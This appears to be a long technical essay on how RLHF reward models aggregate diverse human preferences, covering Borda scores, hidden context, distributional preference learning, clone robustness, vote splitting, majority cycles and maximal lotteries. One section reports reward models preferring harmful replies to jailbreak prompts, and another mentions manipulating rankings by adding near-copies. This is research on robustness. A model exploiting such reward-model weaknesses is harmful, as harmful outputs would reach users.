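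Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, and Lester Ford independently derived the result about total scores in 1957. In 1963, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that no other model based on differences in strength has this property. Replacing $\sigma$ with the normal curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in the 1920s can make the fitted order differ from the Borda order, although Hamilton and colleagues say the two models usually give very similar fits.

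According to Halpern and colleagues, the early researchers assumed the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. The proof does not use that assumption, so it applies to raters who disagree.

### When the majority gains less than the minority loses

In the college chatbot example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A tells students about the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for low-income students, and response B gives them other content. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and gain 1 unit of utility from B, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 10 units from A. A has the higher average utility, at $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ compared with $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for B.

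The reward model instead ranks B above A. Since 80% of users choose B, B's reward exceeds A's by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The difference would be the same whether the grant were worth 2 units or 1,000 to each low-income student. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, training with $\beta = 1$ reduces the probability that the grant information appears to 20%, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces it to about one in a million.

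Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the gap by proving that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile over values of $z$, where each percentile is the response's position among all responses as ranked by a rater with that $z$. Average utility uses the utilities themselves, while the Borda score first converts each one to a percentile. With two responses, a gain of 10 and a gain of 1 both put the preferred response on top, so they count equally. With many responses, a larger gain usually means a higher percentile, but this levels off near the top and bottom. If a rater's utilities roughly follow a normal distribution, the Borda score gives too little weight to extreme ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this harms the low-income students but can be an advantage elsewhere, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences may be dangerous.

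One might think that the trouble comes from majorities that prefer the worse response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it can occur without them:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Second | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Third | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The 10% of raters who get a utility of only 1 from the second response are among the 40% who get none from the first. In every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. The second response still gets the highest reward, because it beats the third 90% of the time, while the first beats each of the others only 60% of the time.

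The fit does order responses by average utility under certain conditions. Let $\epsilon(a)$ be the utility of $a$ for a random $z$ minus its average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues require the deviations $\epsilon(a)$ to be independent and identically distributed across responses. They also need a mild condition that excludes gaps in the distribution around zero, which normal and uniform deviations satisfy. If $a$ then has a higher average utility than $b$, it beats $b$ more than half the time. Because their deviations have the same distribution, $a$ also does at least as well as $b$ against any third response, so $a$ has the higher Borda score.

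These conditions fit random error better than disagreement about values. A rater whose errors are independent across responses and similar in size satisfies them. A rater who dislikes blunt answers will mark all of them down, so the deviations aren't independent. In the Pell Grant example, the utility of the grant information also varies far more between users than that of the other content. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the order can be correct without them. However, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee this.

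### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect hidden context. Instead of one number, the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$ and assumes a normal distribution, so that

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

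where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A categorical version predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility levels. Both choose the parameters that make the raters' choices most likely. The spread is meant to capture variation across $z$, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

In one simulation, responses are numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. The utility of $a$ is $a$ below 0.8, and either $2a$ or 0 with equal probability from 0.8 upwards, so the average utility is always $a$. But the Borda score falls from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it, because a response above 0.8 has zero utility in half of its comparisons. Standard reward learning reproduced this drop. DPL also estimated a high variance above 0.8, which identified the responses whose utility depended on hidden context.

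For the main experiment, published in 2023–24, the team fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each item is a conversation with two possible final responses. For half of the items, raters had picked the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The reward model's input didn't include the objective, but it could be inferred from the prompts, because most of those in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To make the conflict between the objectives harder to detect than it was in the original data, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

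They then collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model's ranking matched the human raters' ranking on ordinary prompts. The risk-averse variants score a response by the 1% quantile of its utility distribution, the level its utility exceeds 99% of the time.

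| Reward model | Objective in training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

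DPL alone raised the jailbreak rate, and the improvement came from risk aversion. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful article was more helpful than a refusal, and it scored higher under both the standard model and DPL's mean. But DPL also gave the article a higher variance, so the article's 1% quantile was below the refusal's.

The best variant scored the harmful response higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on both objectives. This is a substantial difference, but the team only scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the scores. The experiment therefore does not show how a chatbot optimised against them would behave.

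Hidden context in a whole dataset can be measured with $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave their lowest value for the combined data, which reflects the conflict between the two objectives. Because the two versions give such different values on the same data, $r^2$ is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much hidden context any one contains.

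Learning a distribution doesn't solve the Pell Grant problem. If 80% of users choose B, the mean-and-variance version can fit this only by giving B the higher mean. Risk aversion may help or hurt, depending on whether B harms low-income students or A benefits them. The comparisons don't show which, because users make the same choices in both cases. If low-income students lose 10 units when they get B, B has the worst outcomes and a risk-averse rule would avoid it. If they instead gain 10 units when they get A, A has the higher variance, and a rule based on the 1% quantile of a normal distribution would penalise A for it.

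### Later reward models

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) proves that comparisons alone do not determine the means and standard deviations of such a model. Doubling them all leaves every predicted choice probability unchanged. It also doesn't change which response has the higher 1% quantile, so it does not undermine the jailbreak results. A related ambiguity is more troubling for those results, because HH-RLHF has only two responses per conversation and a single choice probability does not determine which of the two has the higher variance. The reward model has to infer that from patterns across many conversations.

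Fang and colleagues' remedy is to also ask whether each response's utility exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the utility exceeds 0 84% of the time and 1 half the time. If utilities are normally distributed, their mean must be 1, because half of them lie above it, and their standard deviation must be about 1. They report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with divided preferences. However, they generated the threshold labels with other reward models or with language models acting as judges. The proof shows that suitable labels would determine the scale, but in these experiments the scale came from other models' scores, not from people's reports of how much they gain.

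A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't show that one group of raters loves a response and another hates it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, criticise DPL's normal version for this reason. Their model generates many possible rewards for a response by gradually removing random noise, the technique behind many image generators, so the distribution of rewards can take any shape. On responses that several people had judged, the model produced several peaks more often when those people disagreed more. Using it in RLHF also improved the policy. One version learned from 569,000 examples with explicit ratings on attributes such as helpfulness. Another learned only from comparisons, for which the team had to invent target rewards a fixed distance apart, so the distances between its peaks partly reflect that choice.

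Other researchers try to recover the hidden context. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes the population consists of several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and lets the weight of each group depend on the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. If these methods succeed, they represent the 80% preference for B as two groups with opposite preferences instead of one uncertain population. A developer who needs a single policy must still decide how to weigh the groups.

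### Is the Borda score a good target?

According to Halpern and colleagues, the case for Borda is that it favours broadly acceptable responses. A response scores well if raters find it better than most alternatives, even if few of them like it best, and polarising responses tend to score poorly. A company that must give millions of people the same chatbot may want this. The classic criticism, which they trace to a 2010 book by the voting theorists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, is that bland responses that nobody minds much can beat distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

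Both sides can cite the following example. Raters compare three poems, one distinctive, one safe and one garbled. Of these raters, 55% rank them distinctive, safe, garbled. The other 45% strongly dislike the distinctive poem and rank them safe, garbled, distinctive. The Borda scores are 0.725 for the safe poem, 0.55 for the distinctive one and 0.225 for the garbled one. A reward model would therefore score the safe poem highest, although a majority of raters prefer the distinctive one to both others.

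A defender of Borda can reply that nobody ranks the safe poem last, while 45% rank the distinctive one below even a garbled text. This is Maskin's argument that a position in a ranking carries information about strength of preference. A critic can respond that this is only a guess about strength, and that a model applying the same rule to every request for a poem will give most users their second choice each time. The dispute is much older than RLHF. The mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda at length, and *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against him.

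The Borda score also only tends to favor broadly acceptable responses. With two responses, a response's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it, so it does not protect a minority with a great deal at stake, as the Pell Grant example shows. With more responses, the protection depends on which alternatives the developer includes. If the developer leaves out the garbled poem, which no rater ranks first, the distinctive poem beats the safe one by 55% to 45%.

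## Why can near-copies of a response change the ranking of the others?

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. If the data include two copies of the same response, comparisons with that response count twice. This can reverse the order of two other responses even though no rater has changed their mind.

### Adding a copy of C

In the A/B/C population, A has the highest Borda score. Adding an exact copy of C puts B first instead, if raters choose between the two copies at random. A wins only 45% of its comparisons with C and now faces C twice, so its score falls to $(0.70+0.45+0.45)/3 \approx 0.533$. B wins 75% of its comparisons with C, so its score rises to 0.60. Enough copies of A would put C first, because C is the only response that beats A.

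| Responses in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.400 | A |
| The same, plus one copy of C | 0.533 | 0.600 | 0.433 | B |
| A, B, C, plus eight copies of A | 0.515 | 0.345 | 0.520 | C |

The policy step magnifies the change. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, and the two copies of C split C's third. With $\beta = 0.1$, adding the copy lowers A's probability from 79% to 11%, and B gets 88%.

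Not every pair of responses can switch places like this. If raters compare each response with opponents drawn from a distribution $q$, the difference between the scores of A and B is

$$\sum_z q(z)\,\big[p(A,z) - p(B,z)\big].$$

Copies change $q$ but not the terms in brackets, so if A does better than B against every opponent, no number of copies can put B ahead. A reversal requires some opponent, here C, against which B does better than A. It can happen without a cycle. The earlier three-response example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has no cycle, but removing the third response would move the first ahead of the second.

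When the Bradley–Terry model fits all the win rates, whichever of two responses has the higher reward also does better against every opponent, so adding copies can't reverse their ranking. Copies can therefore reverse a ranking only when the model is misspecified.

### Three conditions with similar names

Researchers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several conditions, which are easy to confuse.

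| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | Raters' opinions of other responses, with the list of responses fixed | The group's order of A and B |
| Stability when options are added | The list of responses, with raters' opinions fixed | The group's order of A and B |
| Luce's independence | The list from which people choose | The ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B |

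The earlier example, in which raters moved C up their rankings, showed that standard reward modelling violates Arrow's condition. The copy of C shows that it also violates stability.

Luce's condition, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, is about how people choose, whereas the other two are about how a rule combines their opinions. The A/B/C population violates it. Offered only A and B, 70% of raters choose A and 30% choose B, a ratio of 2.3. Offered all three responses, 45% choose A and 30% choose B, a ratio of 1.5. If the condition does hold and every option has some chance of being chosen, each response $y$ has a reward such that the probability of choosing it from a list $Y$ is

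$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} e^{r(y')}}.$$

When the list has only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A fitted reward model's predictions therefore always satisfy Luce's condition, even though the procedure used to fit the model violates the other two conditions.

Stability is debatable as a general requirement. If Maskin is right that a third alternative carries information about strength of preference, a genuinely new response might be a good reason to change the order. A copy of C gives no such information, because the data already contain raters' opinions of C. Voting theorists have a narrower condition for copies, independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987.

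### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted Tideman's condition to reward models. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but two generated responses more often differ by a synonym or a slight change in grammar. Their definition therefore covers responses that are merely close to each other. Take any finite list $M$ of responses and any tolerance $\delta > 0$. There must be a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that, whenever one adds a response $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$,

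$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in M,$$

where $r$ is the reward function learned before the addition and $r'$ the one learned after it. In words, near-copies must get nearly equal rewards, and the existing rewards must barely move. The definition assumes that win rates in the data equal those in the whole population. It is stricter than Tideman's condition, which protects only the winner.

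Standard fitting fails this test. The proof uses a population much like A/B/C, except that raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Response a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Initially a has the highest average win rate, but adding an exact copy of c moves b into first place. The copy is at distance zero from c, so it is within $\epsilon$ of c for every $\epsilon$, yet the rewards still change by a fixed amount.

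To repair this, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. They then minimise

$$-\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y,y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where the last term is a penalty on large rewards. The fitted rewards rank responses by their weighted average win rate. If A, B and C each start with a weight of one third, a copy of C leaves C and its copy with a combined weight of one third. The weighted win rates of A and B don't change, so A stays first.

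Near-copies don't always split their weight equally. In an example from the paper, the possible responses form a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a new point is added 0.1 away from the third corner, it gets a weight of 0.395, and the third corner's weight falls from 0.375 to 0.025. The other two corners each lose less than 0.04, so their influence on the fit hardly changes.

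### What the repair assumes

Computing the weights requires a measure of similarity and a definition of the space of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure similarity by the ordinary distance between these lists. The weighted loss approximates what the standard loss would be if the data covered the whole space evenly. The ranking therefore still depends on a distribution of opponents, but the developer now chooses that distribution by choosing the space. Halpern and colleagues similarly see the method as replacing the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two responses count as close.

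Preferences must also be smooth, meaning that the difference between a rater's rewards for two responses is at most a constant times the distance between the responses. This assumption is doubtful for some small edits. A recipe with a teaspoon of salt and one with a cup may have similar embeddings, but raters will not value them similarly. The method would then treat them as near-copies and reduce the weight of both.

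Whether near-copies get similar rewards also depends on noise in raters' choices. In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, two responses with nearly equal rewards each win about half the time. If every rater instead noticed a typo and reliably chose the clean version, the two versions would get clearly different rewards however close they were, even with the weighted loss. Maximal lotteries have a related problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies do not affect them, but approximate copies can, even if they are arbitrarily close to the original.

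The theory assumes that every pair of responses is compared many times, but in practice a generated response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative.

The researchers tested the weighted method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and also simulated the raters. Of these raters, 40% preferred romance to art and art to food, 30% preferred food to romance and romance to art, and 30% preferred art to food and food to romance. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the original data and art the highest on the data with near-copies. The weighted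 method gave roughly the same rewards on both. This shows that the effect can occur with a neural network and real text as well as with exact win rates, but the researchers designed the population of raters to produce it.

### Near-copies in generated text

Real training data is likely to contain near-copies. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which appears in many paraphrases, orders and lengths. How many variants of an answer reach the raters depends on what the model tends to produce and how the developer samples and filters its responses. If a model gives answer C 60% of the time, and A and B 20% each, C becomes the most common opponent, which puts B first in the A/B/C population.

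The opponents can also change during training. Suppose a developer trains the model, collects new comparisons between its latest responses, and fits a new reward model to those alone. If the model mostly produces B, the new reward model will score A highest, because A beats B. Once the model mostly produces A, the next reward model will score C highest, and the one after that will score B highest. Each reward model would correctly rank the responses by their Borda scores in its own data.

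Whoever supplies the responses can therefore influence the ranking by adding near-copies, without falsifying any comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues mention both deliberate manipulation and accidental duplication as reasons to want robustness to near-copies.

It is unclear how large the effect is in practice. Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study does not show how common near-copies are. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) looked in real rankings for clones, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. It found them in 22 of 48 sets of figure-skating rankings and in 943 of 2,581 sets from small deliberating juries. Such clones can arise by chance when there are few voters, so these figures are little evidence of how common paraphrases are in training data.

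Other evidence concerns leaderboards that rank whole models by comparing their answers. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings, which come from the same family of methods as Bradley–Terry, are vulnerable to redundant entries. In a synthetic test in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight clones to eight agents generally increased ranking errors. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) used scores from Arena, a platform where people vote on models' answers, to simulate entering a second copy of a model. The copy could raise the model's rank a lot on some leaderboards but much less on the text leaderboard. The simulation used the rank of the better-placed copy, so part of the gain may come from having two chances in a noisy ranking. None of these studies measured how near-copies affect a reward model trained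 on human comparisons.

### Choosing one favourite from a longer list

Near-copies cause a different problem when raters see three or more responses at once and pick only their favourite. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, and cat lovers choose at random between "cat" and "feline", the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. A model that satisfies Luce's condition and gives all three guesses equal rewards predicts one third each. Adding a synonym for "cat" therefore lowers the predicted share for "dog" from one half to one third, even though just as many people prefer dogs.

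The formal model has two types of rater and two categories of response. Each type prefers a different category and is indifferent between responses within it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first category, and every list contains two responses from it and one from the second. The majority splits its votes evenly between its two responses, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model fitted with Luce's formula then gives the second category a higher reward, by $\ln(40/30) \approx 0.29$. If every list had one response from each category, the same raters' votes would give the first category a higher reward, by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$.

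More generally, let $p$ be the share of raters who want the first category and $\zeta$ the share of the reference policy's responses that belong to it. If each list contains $K$ responses drawn from that policy, the reward model favours the second category when

$$p < \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

The right side is the average share of first-category responses on lists that contain both categories. For $K = 2$ it is always one half, so a majority can't lose. For $K = 4$ and $\zeta = 0.8$ it is about 0.66, so a category that 60% of raters want gets the lower reward. The majority's votes split more when the model already produces more of what the majority wants.

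Xu and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the policy then puts all its probability on the less popular category, and that direct preference optimisation fails in the same way. This extreme outcome depends on their training objective, in which the weight on reward grows with the amount of data while the KL penalty stays fixed. With the usual objective, the policy shifts probability towards the less popular category but leaves some on the other.

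Some other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to produce each kind of response in proportion to its support, uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. If 60% of raters choose a first-category response over a second-category one, the fit makes each first-category response 1.5 times as likely as each second-category response. With ten responses in each category, the first category gets 60% of the probability, as intended. With ten in the first and 100 in the second, the first gets 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them. Direct preference optimisation avoids the problem when raters compare pairs, because it measures each response's probability relative to its probability under the reference policy, and both probabilities are divided among paraphrases.

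Xu and colleagues used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. They trained reward models based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When each training example had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each example had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. This is consistent with vote splitting, because the three GPT-4 answers would share 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer would get 30%. The test used simulated raters and a single prompt, though they say other prompts gave similar results.

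They suggest converting each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, which they describe as a heuristic that may have other flaws. The conversion does not solve the problem if raters report only their favourite. In the 30/30/40 example, the second-category response would beat each of the others 40 times for every 30 losses, so the fit would be just as wrong. Complete rankings avoid the error because they also record that 60% of raters place both first-category responses above the other one. InstructGPT's raters gave complete rankings, so its data did not have this flaw.

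## Can one score represent majority preferences that form a cycle?

In the A/B/C population, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A score that places A above B and B above C also places A above C, so every score contradicts at least one majority. Merging near-copies doesn't prevent this. When each pair is compared equally often, the standard fit contradicts the narrowest majority, the 55% who prefer C to A. How serious this is depends on how often majorities form cycles and whether a method without scores does better.

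### Agreeing with majorities and matching percentages

A score should at least rank the majority's choice higher in every pair of responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, some score does this exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. If there is no cycle, we can construct the score by starting from any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current one. This path never returns to an earlier response, so it must end at a response that beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

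Checking three responses at a time is enough to tell whether majority preferences contain a cycle. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle. If W beats Y, then W, Y and Z form a cycle. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

A stricter demand is that the score reproduces the percentages under the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model each log-odds is a difference of two rewards, so the log-odds around a loop cancel:

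$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0.$$

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that this condition is also sufficient. If the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses, some set of rewards reproduces all the percentages. Every term in a majority cycle is positive, so the sum around it cannot be zero, and no set of rewards can meet the stricter demand of reproducing all the percentages. In the A/B/C population, for example, the sum is $0.85+1.10+0.20=2.15$.

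The Bradley–Terry model can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose that 60% of raters rank A≻B≻C, 28% rank B≻C≻A and 12% rank C≻B≻A, percentages slightly rounded from an example in the same paper. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. Any score that orders them A, B, C agrees with all three majorities. But under Bradley–Terry, the 60% for A over B and the 88% for B over C imply that 92% prefer A to C, when only 60% do. The fitted model puts B first, matching the Borda scores of 0.64 for B and 0.60 for A. So standard training may not find a score that agrees with every majority, even when one exists.

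The stricter demand is also harder to meet with more responses. When all $n$ responses are compared with one another, there are $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ independent loop conditions, which is one for three responses and 36 for ten. A mixed population would meet them all only by coincidence, so in practice it is more useful to ask how far the percentages are from meeting them.

### Why cycles become near certain

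Liu and colleagues study $m$ raters who each rank $n$ responses at random. If all rankings are equally likely and there are at least three raters and three responses, they prove that

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of raters.

The case of three raters shows where the exponential comes from. Any particular three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three, the raters' rankings within one group are independent of those within another, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether is even lower, because cycles can also cross groups.

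The theorem extends to responses that are not equally popular. In the Luce model, each response $y$ has a positive weight $\lambda_y$. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. If all weights lie between fixed bounds $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$, the exponential bound still holds, but its constants now depend on the number of raters, $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$.

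A cycle somewhere in the list need not involve the best responses, so Liu and colleagues also ask how often there is a majority winner, meaning a response that beats every other one. Under the same model, for a fixed number of raters, they prove that this probability shrinks like

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$$

up to logarithmic factors. That is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three raters, $n^{-2/3}$ for five, and $1/n$ for any even number. The decline is much slower than the exponential one for cycles. With three raters, quadrupling the number of responses only about halves the chance of a winner.

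The probability still goes to zero if some raters don't follow the model. With ten raters, up to four can have any rankings, even identical ones. However, the theorem's explicit upper bound on the probability is very loose. For three raters and equal weights, it falls below 100% only beyond about $10^{30}$ responses. The theorem establishes a trend, which simulations by Liu and colleagues also show, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the probability for a particular prompt.

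### What the random rankings assume

The Luce model gives weights to responses, but in their introduction, Liu and colleagues describe a case in which one whole ranking has a large weight, so that most raters hold it. They say that a majority winner still becomes unlikely. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and the claim is false there. Suppose each of three raters independently holds one particular ranking with probability 90%. There is a 97.2% chance that at least two of them hold it, in which case the majority follows that ranking on every pair, however many responses there are.

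The bounds on the weights also exclude most kinds of lasting consensus. If the largest weight is nine times the smallest, up to 90% of raters can prefer one response to another. But the share who rank any one response first is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\max}+(n-1)\lambda_{\min}},$$

which is 50% with ten responses and 0.9% with 1,000. Nothing can remain a common favourite as the list grows. Raters who know the answer to a factual question behave differently, because they rank the correct answer above every wrong one, however many wrong ones there are.

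Without the lower bound, there can still be a majority winner as the list of responses grows. Suppose each response has a tenth of the weight of the one before it. Then 90% of raters rank the first response at the top, even if the list is endless, and with three raters it is the majority winner at least 97% of the time. The probability of a cycle among lower-ranked responses still approaches certainty as the list grows, but in this population the cycle would matter little, because a well-trained model would rarely give those responses.

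The model also limits what the theorem shows about large populations. Raters who follow it choose between any two responses as in the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards $\ln \lambda_y$. If the raters are a sample from a large population, that population's preference percentages therefore contain no cycle, and a reward model can represent them perfectly. The cycles come from having few raters. For example, if one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefer it, but a majority of three randomly chosen raters prefers the other response 26% of the time. With 101 raters, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

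The theorem therefore concerns majorities among the people who did the rating. Those are the right majorities to study if the model should serve those people, but the theorem has much less bearing on a broad public that the raters only represent. The A/B/C cycle, by contrast, comes from groups with conflicting rankings, so sampling more raters from the same groups would only confirm it.

### How often real majorities lack a winner

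In political elections, cycles that leave no winner are rare. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a majority winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes one of the exceptions, which it calls the first documented case in which voters could rank all the candidates and no candidate beat every other.

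Winners were less common in 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, where *BallotRank* found one in 73.6% of polls. The remaining polls did not necessarily all have cycles, because a tie can also leave a poll without a winner, especially when the poll is small.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two causes, using data that include votes, sports results and city rankings. A strict majority winner existed in 86% of cases. In another 8%, some option lost to no other but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other, which implies a cycle. For the city rankings, the figures were 37%, 28% and 35%. Cycles are therefore rare in politics but not in all rankings.

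*Attention Limited Reward Learning* tested the loop condition on Arena votes comparing language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part of the log-odds, which no score can fit, made up 4.2% of their total squared size, weighted by the number of votes. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. In the A/B/C population, with equal weights, the cyclic part is 78%.

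The test rejects an exact fit for these models, but a single score still fits them closely. The evidence of misfit weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The items compared were whole models, with votes pooled over many prompts and people, so strong disagreement about a single prompt could average out. The misfit might also come from raters' limited attention instead of conflicting values.

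Some studies report far more cycles, but their voters are not people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures such as accuracy and running time as voters ranking language models, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It counted a subject if any three of six measures produced a cycle, so there were many ways for each subject to be counted. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' own choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings, much as the A/B/C cycle comes from mixing three consistent groups.

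None of these studies measured how often majority preferences among human raters form cycles over many responses to one prompt, which is the case that matters for the theorems.

### Choosing by lottery

Maximal lotteries, mentioned earlier as a way around Arrow's theorem, let a model avoid committing to one response. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically.

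Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every response $z$,

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z)\ge 0.$$

In words, raters choose a response drawn from the lottery over any fixed alternative at least half the time on average. The same is true against any other lottery. Such a lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

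In the A/B/C population, the margins are 0.40 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. The lottery breaks even against each response:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & 0.10\,p_C - 0.40\,p_B = 0,\\
\text{against B:}\quad & 0.40\,p_A - 0.50\,p_C = 0,\\
\text{against C:}\quad & 0.50\,p_B - 0.10\,p_A = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is 50% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets little because its probability only has to offset C's narrow win over A.

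By comparison, a policy fully optimised against the fitted rewards always answers A, even though 55% of raters would prefer C. No alternative policy would be preferred to the lottery by a majority of raters. But whichever response the lottery draws, a majority would have preferred a different one.

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model, a network that receives a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

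$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that raters prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies neither of which can gain by changing alone. For one prompt and a finite list of responses, it is the maximal lottery. Real response spaces are too large to solve directly, so developers train the policy against opponents based on its own earlier versions.

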